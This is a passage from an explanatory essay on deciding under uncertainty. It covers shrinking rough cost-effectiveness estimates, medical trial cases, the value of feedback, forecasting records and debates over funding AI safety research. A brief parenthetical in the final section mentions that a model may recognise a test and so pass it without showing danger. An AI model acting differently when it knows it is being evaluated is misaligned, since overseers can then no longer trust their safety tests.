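A charity's cost-effectiveness estimate doesn't come with a number of reviews, but it does have a margin of error. Let m be the average value of projects of this kind and s their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. Let x be the estimate for one project and t the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. If both the projects and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then the best guess after seeing the estimate is

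posterior mean = (m/s² + x/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

This is an average of m and x in which the less certain number gets less weight. (Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.)

Suppose projects do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a new project would do 100 units. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 50, the estimate gets a weight of 1/2,500, or 0.0004, compared with 1 for the prior. The posterior mean is (1 + 0.04)/1.0004, or about 1.04. If the error has a standard deviation of only 1, the estimate and the prior get equal weight and the posterior mean is 50.5.

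| Standard deviation of the error | Best guess after an estimate of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.04 |

The rough estimate of 100 hardly matters because, under these assumptions, almost no projects are worth anything like 100, while errors of that size are common. More independent estimates help, but slowly. Four independent estimates of 100 would have a combined error of 25 and raise the best guess only to 1.16.

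Karnofsky applies the same formula to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic unless you hand over a few dollars. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Suppose your prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim of X has an error as large as X. The posterior mean is then X/(X² + 1), which falls from about 0.1 for a claim of 10 to about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so the larger claim gives you less reason to pay.

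The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-founded the charity Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but said that the prior is not always normal or log-normal (a distribution in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve). For example, some health programmes save more money than they cost, so they are more cost-effective than any ordinary scale can show. He also denied that a log-normal prior was right for Pascal's mugging.

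The shape of the prior matters because it can have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous values are rare but not practically impossible. As a crude example, suppose 99 projects in 100 achieve nothing and the other one does 100 units of good, so the average is still 1. An estimate of 100 with an error of 50 is about 7.4 times as probable for the good project as for a useless one. The odds that the project is good therefore rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, a probability of about 7%, and the posterior mean is about 6.9, compared with 1.04 under the bell curve. If the error is 1, the posterior mean is practically 100, which is more sensible than the bell curve's 50.5, because someone who had measured a value of 100 that precisely should conclude that the bell curve was wrong.

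Karnofsky replied that a normal or log-normal prior is a more reasonable approximation than Ord thought, even for Pascal's mugging, and that most of his argument does not depend on it. His main point, that nobody should take the rough estimate literally, holds even in the heavy-tailed example, where the best guess is still 93% lower.

The conclusion about larger claims is less certain. If projects that do 1,000 units of good are a tenth as common as projects that do 100, an equally rough claim of 1,000 deserves about as much weight as a claim of 100. It deserves less if the 1,000-unit projects are rarer than that, and more if they are more common. For projects nobody has tried, people may have no good way to find out how common the 1,000-unit ones are.

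### "Do not act without trial evidence"

This rule would have kept doctors from using many useless treatments, but it seems to forbid parachutes too. Smith and Pell (2003), in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, searched the medical literature for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They proposed that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine organise one and take part in it.

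Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) ran a trial of parachutes, reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They approached 92 people on aircraft and enrolled 23, most of them members of the research team. They gave parachutes to 12 and empty backpacks to 11, and all 23 jumped from aircraft parked on the ground, falling 0.6 metres on average. Nobody died or had a serious injury, so the trial found no benefit from parachutes. The people who did not take part had been flying at an average height of about 9,100 metres.

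The joke illustrates a real problem in trials. Doctors who already believe in a treatment may keep the patients who need it most out of a trial, because they don't want to risk giving them a placebo. The trial may then find no benefit among patients who had little to gain. But Yeh and colleagues wrote on a BMJ blog that they consider randomisation critical for the vast majority of modern treatments, since few are likely to work nearly as well as a parachute.

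Parachutes don't need a trial because people already know that almost everyone who falls from a plane without a parachute dies within minutes, and that almost everyone who jumps with one survives. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, checked how often doctors know something similar about a treatment. They went through 822 articles that cited the parachute paper and found 35 that defended a specific medical practice by comparing it to a parachute.

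Researchers had completed, started or planned trials of 22 of these practices, although the comparison implied that a trial would be absurd. The trials clearly supported six practices and rejected five, including stents for narrowed kidney arteries and routine pressure monitoring inside the skull after severe brain injury. Results were mixed for another five, and trials of the other six had stopped early or had no results yet.

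Even the successes were much less effective than parachutes. One was the drug nivolumab for advanced melanoma, which raised one-year survival from 42% to 73%. For five of the successes, Hayes and colleagues could calculate how many patients doctors had to treat for one more to benefit, and the number ranged from three to nine.

Hayes and colleagues count the mixed results as positive and get a success rate of 11 in 22, about the same as for medical trials in general. They infer that doctors who compare treatments to parachutes are no better than average at picking ones that work. That inference is premature because the 22 include unfinished trials. Of the 16 practices with results, trials clearly supported 38%, or 69% if mixed results count. The practices nobody had tried to test may also be the most parachute-like, since they include mechanical ventilation for injured lungs and emergency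 surgery for bleeding around the brain. Still, trials rejected five practices whose defenders had thought the benefit too obvious to test.

Face masks were a harder case. In early 2020, people in east Asia wore masks everywhere, while officials in Europe and North America repeatedly told the public not to. By April the Czech government and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were recommending masks, but the World Health Organization and Public Health England were not, according to the editorial *Covid-19: should the public wear face masks?* (2020). In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues (2020) argued for masks on the precautionary principle: roughly, that people may guard against a serious danger before the science is settled.

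Several scientists wrote to the BMJ to object. Lazzarino, Steptoe and colleagues (2020), in *Covid-19: Important potential side effects*, warned that masks might also do harm. Robling (2020), in *Variable uptake of face masks could reinforce health inequalities*, acknowledged the parachute argument and pointed out that even parachutes need quality control and trained users. *Urgency and uncertainty* (2020) criticised a summary for the public, co-written by Greenhalgh, for declaring that "the science says yes", and argued that such unequivocal advocacy went beyond what anyone knew.

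The critics were right that masks are not like parachutes, because nobody could see the effect of masks just by looking. On any given day, most people without a mask did not catch COVID, and some people with one did. The complaint about overclaiming was also fair, because an argument for trying masks before the evidence is in can't show that they work.

But asking for a trial first did not settle what to do in April 2020, because nobody had run a trial of masks against COVID, and advice to go without them had no trial behind it either. Governments needed to know how much masks reduced transmission when ordinary people wore them in daily life. In 2021, researchers who had promoted masks in hundreds of villages in Bangladesh reported a modest reduction in COVID with symptoms, but governments had to choose long before then.

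### "A plausible mechanism is enough"

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had anti-arrhythmic drugs that suppressed the extra beats. As Howick and colleagues recount, doctors prescribed these drugs widely, believing they would prevent deaths, until a placebo-controlled trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

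In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug had already reduced, then randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

Doctors had been right about most of the mechanism. The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. The drugs could also cause dangerous heart rhythms. The extra beats were a proxy outcome, something observable that doctors used in place of the outcome they cared about. Doctors needed to know whether patients on the drugs lived longer, and they could learn that only by counting deaths.

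An explanation with several steps is also less probable than it feels. If three things must be true for a treatment to work, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%. Even if they are all true, the treatment may have other effects that the explanation leaves out.

Still, a good mechanism raises the prior, and the lack of any possible mechanism is an excellent reason to doubt homeopathy. The case for parachutes also rests on a mechanism, but engineers can measure how much a canopy slows a fall and how hard a landing people can survive. Hayes and colleagues add that falling from a plane harms people in only one way, while most diseases have several causes, so blocking one of them may not change the outcome. A mechanism deserves more weight when people have checked more of its steps and when there are fewer other routes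 to the outcome.

### "No evidence of harm, so carry on"

Doctors who prescribed the heart drugs before CAST could truthfully have said that they had seen no evidence of harm. A doctor who treated 20 patients with the same risks as those in the trial would have seen, on average, 0.7 deaths over ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. She would probably have seen a death or two and attributed them to the heart attacks, so she could not have learned from her own patients that the drugs more than doubled the risk of death.

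Parents had even less chance of noticing a danger in how their babies slept. Experts once recommended putting babies to sleep on their stomachs because they thought this made choking on vomit less likely. According to Howick and colleagues, large epidemiological studies later found that it increased the risk of sudden infant death syndrome. These deaths are rare, so nearly every family that followed the advice would have seen no harm. Researchers had to compare large numbers of babies to detect the increased risk.

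In medicine, nobody seems to have measured the harms of many treatments. Howick and colleagues found figures on harms for only 577 (37%) of their 1,567 treatments. Of those 577, 127 (22%) had a statistically significant harmful effect. If the same share of the other 990 were harmful, more than 200 of them would be harmful with no evidence of harm. That is probably an overestimate, because researchers are more likely to measure harms where they expect them, as with drugs, but the true number is unlikely to be zero.

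A treatment that causes some harm can still be a good choice, since its benefit may be larger. Nor should people abandon something useful just because someone can imagine it hurting them. Before relying on a clean safety record, a doctor or regulator should ask who would have noticed the harm and how they would have distinguished it from other problems. Paracetamol's long record at normal doses, for example, is reassuring because many countries collect reports of side effects.

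### "Act on the highest expected value"

This rule usefully treats doing nothing as one option among others. It can also recommend a long shot, which a demand for trial evidence would rule out. But the option with the highest estimate is often the one whose value has been most overestimated.

If an analyst evaluates ten projects that would each do exactly 1 unit of good, and her estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 50, the highest of her ten estimates will be about 78 on average. If she funds that project, she will get only 1 unit of good. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it happens even though each of her estimates, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high.

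People who know that their estimates are rough often reduce them by a round number. In 2010 Will Crouch, of Giving What We Can, defended a charity that treats children for parasitic worms. The charity spent about 74% of its money on deworming programmes, and a published estimate put the cost of deworming at $3.40 for each year of healthy life gained. Crouch assumed that the charity wasted the other 26%, which raised the cost to $4.60, still very cheap. His adjustment allowed for waste at the charity but not for errors in the published estimate. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that GiveWell later found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates. The $3.40 figure turned out to be about a hundred times too low.

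The right correction depends on how much projects really differ from one another compared with how much the estimates err. GiveWell's readers could not agree on this. One of them, David Barry, started from a published cost of $100 per life saved and assumed that it put a charity in the top 5%. If the best charities in the middle 95% are 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, a typical charity would spend about $4,500 to save a life. If they are only ten times as cost-effective, a typical charity would spend about $260. (Barry later realised that he should have adjusted the $100 as well.)

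Karnofsky admits that he cannot say what the right prior is. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and nobody has good averages for any of them. He therefore prefers to rely on an overall judgment and say openly that it is an intuition, though he concedes that this can become an excuse for believing what one wants. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) also criticises the idea that a Bayesian prior solves the problem.

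Where people have made similar estimates before, they can check how those turned out. If projects that an analyst estimated at 100 achieved about 30 on average, her next estimate of 100 should probably be read as about 30, and no one has to agree on a formula to make this adjustment. This check isn't possible for kinds of work with no finished projects.

Ord and others pointed out that this is an objection to calculating expected value badly, not to maximising it. In principle they are right, since a proper estimate is already adjusted for its own unreliability. But Amodei, commenting on the same post, thought the practical problem was just as important. He argued that people tend to drop the caveats once they write down probabilities and multiply them, and that experienced people often do better with rough common sense than with explicit calculations.

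Similar disagreements come up over AI. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who call for drastic action on AI rely on stories and improvised models. Its author uses "evidence" to mean rigorous studies that other researchers have corroborated. The author would fund causes that have such evidence, and thinks most work on AI risk is unlikely to succeed and might do harm.

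A commenter replied that good evidence about global health is not good evidence that global health work does more good than AI work. The comparison is uncertain if the value of either cause is uncertain. The commenter agreed that people should shrink highly uncertain estimates, and that many advocates of AI work fail to do so, but said that the comparison depends on how far to shrink them and could favour either cause.

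A donor who gives to AI work does give up an option with better evidence behind it. But she can't conclude from weaker evidence that the work does less good without some view of how widely the value of such work varies and how large the errors in estimating it are. If the value of AI safety projects follows a bell curve, like that of ordinary projects, even a very high estimate should hardly change her view. If a few projects do far more good than the rest, the estimate should change her view a good deal more, though still much less than it suggests.

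## Whether missing feedback is a reason not to act

A donor can fund a project because of a careful estimate that turns out to be wrong. If the project provides school breakfasts, she might notice that attendance hasn't risen and move her money elsewhere. But she might never discover the error if she funded research meant to prevent a catastrophe decades from now. Some people think this is reason enough not to fund such research, however good the estimate looks.

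Lacking feedback is different from lacking trials. A donor whose bednets go to a country that has cancelled its malaria survey gets little feedback, but trials from other places still give her evidence that nets work. A cook who invents a soup has no evidence that anyone will like it, but she will get feedback when she serves it at lunch.

### What feedback does

Feedback lets people correct errors before they grow. Someone who walks ten kilometres across a moor in fog, heading two degrees too far to the left, will miss their destination by about 350 metres. If the fog lifts briefly at every kilometre and they take aim again, they will miss by only about 35 metres, even though they still veer two degrees to the left each time.

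Feedback also lets people choose between methods. Suppose a foundation funds 100 projects, of which 10 work, and keeps only those that pass a trial. If the trial is as reliable as the one in the earlier example about base rates, about 64% of the projects it keeps will work. If it tests those projects again, and the errors in the two tests are independent, the share rises to about 97%. A foundation that can't test anything keeps funding all 100, of which 10% work.

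Over time, feedback also trains people's judgement. A vet who has handled thousands of cows can often tell that one is ill before she can say why, because she found out what was wrong with earlier ones that were ill.

In his 2016 document for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalls that in 2007 he considered any one person's reasoning extremely unreliable. He thought good ideas came almost entirely from trying something, adjusting it and trying again. He put little faith in projections of how many lives an ambitious project would save, and looked instead at who was running it and how many chances they would have to discover something unexpected. Most charities looked weak to him by this standard, and work on AI risk looked especially weak.

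### When experience can be trusted

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how people's intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were excellent. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed and, to their surprise, agreed about most things. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that an intuition deserves trust only if the situation contains reliable cues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

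Some nurses who care for very ill newborns meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they used. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

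People can also get feedback and not learn from it. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know each one and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school indicated that the assessments were practically worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. People's confidence often depends on how well their information fits together, and flimsy information can fit together very well. They also think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman is especially interested in professionals who get good feedback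 on short-term judgements but "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback from their long-term failures. He thinks this makes them overconfident.

AI safety researchers could easily be in this position. A researcher may learn within days whether her experiment gives a clear result, but not whether her research agenda makes a catastrophe less likely. Her skill at running experiments may make her and her funders too confident about the agenda.

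However, Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, judgements that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. An engineer can calculate that a new bridge design will stand up before anyone has built it. Her calculation relies on measurements of steel that people have checked many times, but nobody has comparable measurements for the AI systems that worry people most.

Feedback can also mislead people. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where people learn something from the setting where they apply it. It calls a learning environment kind if the two settings match closely and wicked if they don't. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) repeats two of Hogarth's examples. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because she soon finds out whether it rained, while an emergency room doctor works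 in a wicked one, presumably because he often doesn't hear what happens to his patients after they leave.

Kahneman and Klein retell a case from Hogarth in which misleading feedback may have been worse than none. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them fell ill because he had infected them, which made his intuitions seem excellent.

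People can create a wicked environment by pursuing whatever feedback they can get. If funders judge a safety team by how many papers it publishes, the team will probably get better at publishing papers.

### How long-range forecasts have turned out

Anyone who acts without feedback has to rely on predicting what their work will do, and the record of long-range predictions is not encouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting political events far ahead.

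Kahneman and Klein think the task is impossible because large historical developments are too complex. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. That was about as likely as three tossed coins all landing heads, and nobody can say what would have followed. Some long-range forecasts are possible, though. A demographer can estimate fairly well how many 40-year-olds France will have in 2050, since nearly all of them are already alive. But predicting whether a research programme will avert a disaster seems closer to Tetlock's questions than to the demographer's.

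A more recent study, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked 169 people directly about threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute summarises in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

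Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability they gave to what happened on three tests of language models, and to AI systems reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
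| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

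In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, so their better result on AI may reflect general optimism about technology. Much the same advances in language models probably also explain all four AI results, which makes them closer to one surprise than to four.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though still no better than extending the trend.

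The no-change rule can do well for a long time and then fail when it matters most. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. In every year without one, a forecaster who said 0% will score slightly better than one who said 1%. There is an 82% chance of twenty such years in a row, and by then most people will trust the forecaster who said 0%, even though 1% was correct.

The institute had hoped that forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions would help show whose views on long-term risk to trust. It found almost no correlation between that accuracy and how worried forecasters were about existential risk, so the results so far do not favour either side. The next questions resolve in 2030.

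These records are a reason to distrust both detailed predictions about what AI safety research will achieve and confident predictions that AI will turn out to be harmless without it.

### Kaufman's argument

In his 2015 talk, Kaufman used the problem of feedback to argue against giving money to work on AI risk. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who get good feedback tend to succeed, and people who don't tend to go in random directions.
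2. People working on AI risk cannot tell real progress from the appearance of progress.
3. Donors should prefer work whose results people can check.
4. Donors should therefore fund the best global poverty charities, not work on AI risk.

The work on AI risk that Kaufman had in mind was mainly mathematics. Researchers might decide that a safe AI system would need certain properties, and that proving certain theorems would help them build one. They might then prove the theorems and win the respect of mathematicians. But if they were wrong about which theorems would help, they would have no way to find out, and Kaufman wrote that "Everything will still seem like it's going well."

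Kaufman was willing to act on imperfect feedback. He tried to put about half of his effort into growing the effective altruism movement because he thought the feedback was good enough to make progress, even though it is hard to know what leads someone to join. He objected that AI risk work had practically no feedback.

### Planning for a game nobody has played

Defenders of AI safety research sometimes answer the first premise with an analogy. Two equally skilled teams are about to play a complicated board game for the first time. One spends an hour studying the rulebook and discussing strategies, while the other throws its rulebook away and watches television. The first team has had no feedback, and some of its clever ideas may backfire, but you would probably bet on it because its planning only has to be better than no planning.

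This is a good answer to the claim that people without feedback go in random directions. But the first team has a rulebook that explains exactly how to win, and its members have presumably learned from losing other games. Nobody has a rulebook for AI systems much more capable than people. If the team had studied the rules of the wrong game, it might have done worse than a team with no preconceptions.

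A team can also look for its own mistakes before it starts. Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's "premortem", in which team members imagine that their plan has been a disaster and spend two minutes writing down why. This can bring out doubts that somebody already has but hasn't mentioned, though it won't reveal a mistake that nobody on the team can see.

Kaufman's first premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version holds. People can make progress without feedback on their current work if they rely on what they or others have already checked. The less they have of this, the more likely they are to drift.

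### Predicting results without seeing them

The second premise treats two questions as one, as one reply to Kaufman's talk points out. One is whether people can observe the consequences of their work and correct it. People working on existential risk cannot, at least not as they could in an experiment, because there is only one try. The other is whether people can be justified in predicting those consequences, and they may be.

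Imagine that a tyrannical government keeps a group of donors underground. They receive an income, which they can give to any charity, but they never hear what becomes of the money. They would still use what they already knew to choose the charity that seemed best, rather than conclude that all charities were equally good.

However, what they already knew would include trial results, which are feedback that other people had gathered. The reply to Kaufman similarly points out that the founders of a bednet charity had to choose nets before seeing their own nets work, but researchers had been testing treated nets since the 1980s. Someone predicting the effects of AI safety research has to rely on feedback from less similar cases, such as weaker AI systems or other dangerous technologies.

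Researchers cannot observe how much they have reduced the risk, as the second premise states, but it doesn't follow that they can have no idea. The premise is also less true of the field now than in 2015. In 2022 Kaufman explained that he had mainly been criticising the approach of MIRI, the organisation that Karnofsky had also doubted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that he says had an enormous impact on the field, came out about a year after his talk. When he later interviewed one of its co-authors, he liked the emphasis on grounding work in empirical feedback. Researchers can now test many of their ideas on working AI systems, although these tests measure proxy outcomes.

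### What else the money could do

Even if researchers can predict their effects to some extent, donors might do more good by funding work that people can check. The reply to Kaufman answers this third premise with a story. You are driving along a remote road with no phone signal when you see a man with a flat tyre. You have a spare and know how to fit it. Then you notice someone lying motionless further along the road. You have no medical training and don't know how to help them, but you would still go to them instead of changing the tyre, because a life is so much more important.

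The story is convincing partly because going over to look takes only a few minutes and would tell you a great deal. The person may be asleep or need something simple. If there is nothing you can do, you can go back and change the tyre. The story is therefore a good argument for investigating an important problem, but a weaker one for paying for a remedy that you can never check.

The alternative in the story is also much less important than the one donors face, since bednets save lives. For a closer comparison, imagine that the man with the flat tyre is bleeding badly and you know how to stop it. Further along the road, a bus carrying fifty people is sinking into a lake, and you don't know how to get them out. You have time to try only one rescue. If you are certain to save the man, and have more than a 1 in 50 chance of saving everyone on the bus, going to the bus will save more people on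 average. But if you have never tried anything like it, you may not be able to tell whether your chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes a similar point about alternatives in its comments. A commenter argued that doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and that nobody has rigorous evidence for that either. The author replied that donors are choosing between acting on AI without evidence and acting on another cause with evidence. This is a good answer to the board game analogy, in which the other team only watches television, but it doesn't settle how much donors should discount the estimates for AI work.

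Another commenter suggests a rule of thumb that if one cause is ten times as certain as another, donors should divide the estimate for the less certain cause by a hundred. Under the bell-curve formula for adjusting rough estimates, this is about right when the errors in both estimates are much larger than the real differences between projects. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors have standard deviations of 10 and 100, the less certain estimate gets about a hundredth of the weight of the other. But if the errors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, it gets about half the weight of the other.

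Two rounds of testing raised the share of projects that work at the foundation with 100 projects from 10% to 97%. Suppose 10% of projects also work in a field with no feedback, and the others do nothing. To make up for the discount, a project in that field would have to do about ten times as much good when it works as one that passed both tests. People who worry about human extinction think far more than ten times as much is at stake. A critic can reply that 10% is a guess, and may be far too optimistic in a field where nobody has ever confirmed a success. Some of the projects may also do harm.

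So the third premise is a sensible default when the stakes are similar. When they differ greatly, donors need to estimate roughly how often work without feedback succeeds, which is hard.

### Why Kaufman changed his mind

In his 2022 post, Kaufman follows the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt in dividing good work into two phases. Phase 1 is indirectly useful work, such as finding out what would help, comparing options and building capacity. Phase 2 improves the world more directly, for example by distributing bednets or detecting disease outbreaks. In 2015 Kaufman saw that nobody knew which work on existential risk would help, and he took this as a reason to give elsewhere. He later realised that finding out which work would help was a strong candidate for Phase 1 work.

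Suppose a donor has £100 and knows of a charity that does 1 unit of good per pound. There is a 10% chance that a neglected field contains a project that would do 5 units per pound. Otherwise, it contains nothing useful. If she gave the whole £100 to the field, she would do 50 units of good on average, compared with 100 from the charity. But if she could pay £10 to find out whether the project exists, and then give the other £90 to the better option, she would do 126 units on average. The information is worth more than it costs, even though she will probably end up giving to the charity anyway.

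This works only if she can recognise a good project when she looks for one. If she would miss a good project half the time, the average falls to 108 units. If her chance of recognising one is below about 28%, she should give everything to the charity at once. Research into what would help therefore needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones, which may also be hard in a field with poor feedback.

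Kaufman thinks the research succeeded. Other people funded it, and by 2022 he thought it was much clearer which work would directly reduce existential risk. His main evidence was a list of concrete projects to protect people from biological threats. Some projects of this kind can get reasonable feedback. For example, a team that builds a system to detect new epidemics can check whether it detects ordinary flu. Kaufman still valued feedback, and he had found more existential risk work that could get it.

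He was still convinced by the arguments against putting too much into Phase 1. In the original talk he had warned that a movement could not keep growing for its own sake and then suddenly turn itself into one that helps people. In 2022 he did not tell donors to move their money from poverty to existential risk, because he thought the best direct projects on existential risk were short of people, not money. But he thought someone who was earning money to give away and wanted to do directly useful work would probably achieve more by working on existential risk than on poverty, depending on their skills.

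### How far the historical cases carry

By 2016, Karnofsky had changed his mind about how much feedback people need. He saw a reasonable hope of doing a lot of good with little of it, especially for people who reason carefully from facts. The history of philanthropy helped persuade him. He and his colleagues had gone through 100 claimed successes and talked to large foundations, and they found more impressive successes than he had expected. Many seemed to have involved little feedback, and had turned out much as their funders originally planned.

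He also read about research organisations such as Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, which had little competition or accountability but produced a lot of value by aiming for long-run results. He was struck by how often past thinkers had reached correct conclusions from a few facts and simple logic. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who pioneered utilitarianism, for example, called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts.

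These could be examples of survivorship bias, in which people notice successes and overlook failures. If 10,000 people each back a hunch and one in a hundred is right by luck, historians will have 100 successes to write about. Karnofsky doubted that this explained the philanthropic successes, because he had found that many of them came from a few of the largest foundations. He also thought it less likely in science, because many scientists had made several important contributions, sometimes in different fields. He looked for cases where famous scientists had been badly wrong about subjects outside their specialities, and found fewer than he expected.

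His argument about foundations is weaker than it looks. If each project had a 1% chance of a famous success, a foundation with 20 projects would have three or more successes only about one time in a thousand, so luck would be a poor explanation for that record. But a foundation with 2,000 projects could expect 20 successes. The largest foundations have probably backed the most projects, so we would need to know how many of those projects failed to judge whether luck explains the successes.

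The argument about individual thinkers is better, since one person is unlikely to be right many times by luck. But a scientist who makes many claims has more chances to be right, and historians may remember the correct claims best. Bentham derived many of his views from the same few principles, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated predictions would. People also judge him by modern moral standards that he helped to shape.

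Many of these successes probably involved more feedback than Karnofsky's account suggests. Bell Labs had little competition, but its physicists could measure whether a transistor amplified a signal. The Rockefeller Foundation's wheat programme in Mexico didn't have to make a profit, but its breeders grew two generations of wheat a year and could see which plants resisted disease. These organisations weren't selected by customers or rivals, but they could still correct their mistakes by experiment.

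In every case, the results also became visible eventually, since Karnofsky could not otherwise have counted it as a success. If a project had prevented a war nobody knew was coming, he could not have told it apart from one that prevented nothing. History therefore gives some support to working for years without feedback on something that will visibly succeed or fail in the end, but much less to work whose results nobody will ever see.

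Karnofsky kept much of his old view. He still attributed the overwhelming majority of advances to feedback, competition and selection, and thought much of the effective altruism community gave these too little weight. He also insisted on investigating ideas thoroughly before betting on them. For people with very little time to think about how to do good, he considered it "highly defensible" to support GiveWell's top charities instead of more speculative work.

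Karnofsky's advice makes sense because thorough investigation can partly replace feedback. Someone who spends months on a proposal may find mistakes that would otherwise appear only when the work failed. A donor with one free evening can't do this, so unless she trusts somebody who has, she has a better reason than Karnofsky to give elsewhere when feedback is missing.

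## What can stand in for feedback in AI risk reduction

A village beside a river starts teaching its children to swim. A child drowns there only about once every ten years, so the villagers would have to wait decades to see whether the lessons save lives. But at the end of the summer they can count how many children can swim 50 metres, and use that number as a proxy outcome.

A proxy outcome is useful evidence only if a good result is more probable when the work reduces the risk than when it doesn't. Suppose most children learn to swim 50 metres in 90% of the programmes that prevent drownings, and in 30% of those that don't. A good result then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the probability that a programme prevents drownings from 50% to 75%. The villagers could also ask parents whether they like the lessons, but if parents like 80% of the programmes that prevent drownings and 75%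 of those that don't, their approval raises the probability only from 50% to 52%.

A proxy can become less informative when people aim at it. If instructors spend the whole summer preparing children for the 50-metre test in a warm, calm pool, perhaps 80% of the programmes that don't prevent drownings will do well on it. A good result will then raise the probability that a programme prevents drownings to only 53%.

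AI safety researchers can't count the catastrophes they have averted, so they look at how many people adopt their work, whether it repairs failures in the laboratory, and what happens in real incidents. (They also use tests that find no danger, which are weak evidence if a model can recognise a test.)

### Adoption and hidden failure

Researchers can count citations, software developers can count users, and the people running any project can see whether donors renew its funding. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, warns that a project can do well on all of these measures without making anyone safer. It uses the term "hidden failure" for projects that don't have a positive impact although the people running them think they do.

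The post treats a project's impact as its adoption multiplied by its effectiveness. A safety tool with 10,000 users has no impact if its effectiveness is zero, but its makers will see only how many people use it.

According to the post, projects fail because they address the wrong problem, choose the wrong solution or carry it out poorly. The swimming lessons would address the wrong problem if the children who drown have fallen through ice in winter. They would be the wrong solution if learning to swim in a pool didn't help children in a fast current, and poorly carried out if the instructor often missed class. The villagers would soon notice a missing instructor, but they could run full classes for years without discovering either of the other mistakes.

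In the post's example, research on AI fairness addresses the wrong problem if the main danger comes from AI systems with unintended aims. Fairness researchers would presumably dispute this.

One commenter notes that people who are bad at making money soon find out, because market competition is harsh. A safety project, by contrast, can continue as long as its funders like it. Funders and the researchers who cite the project mostly get no feedback about the final outcome either, so their approval is a weak independent check. They can still be useful critics, since experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help.

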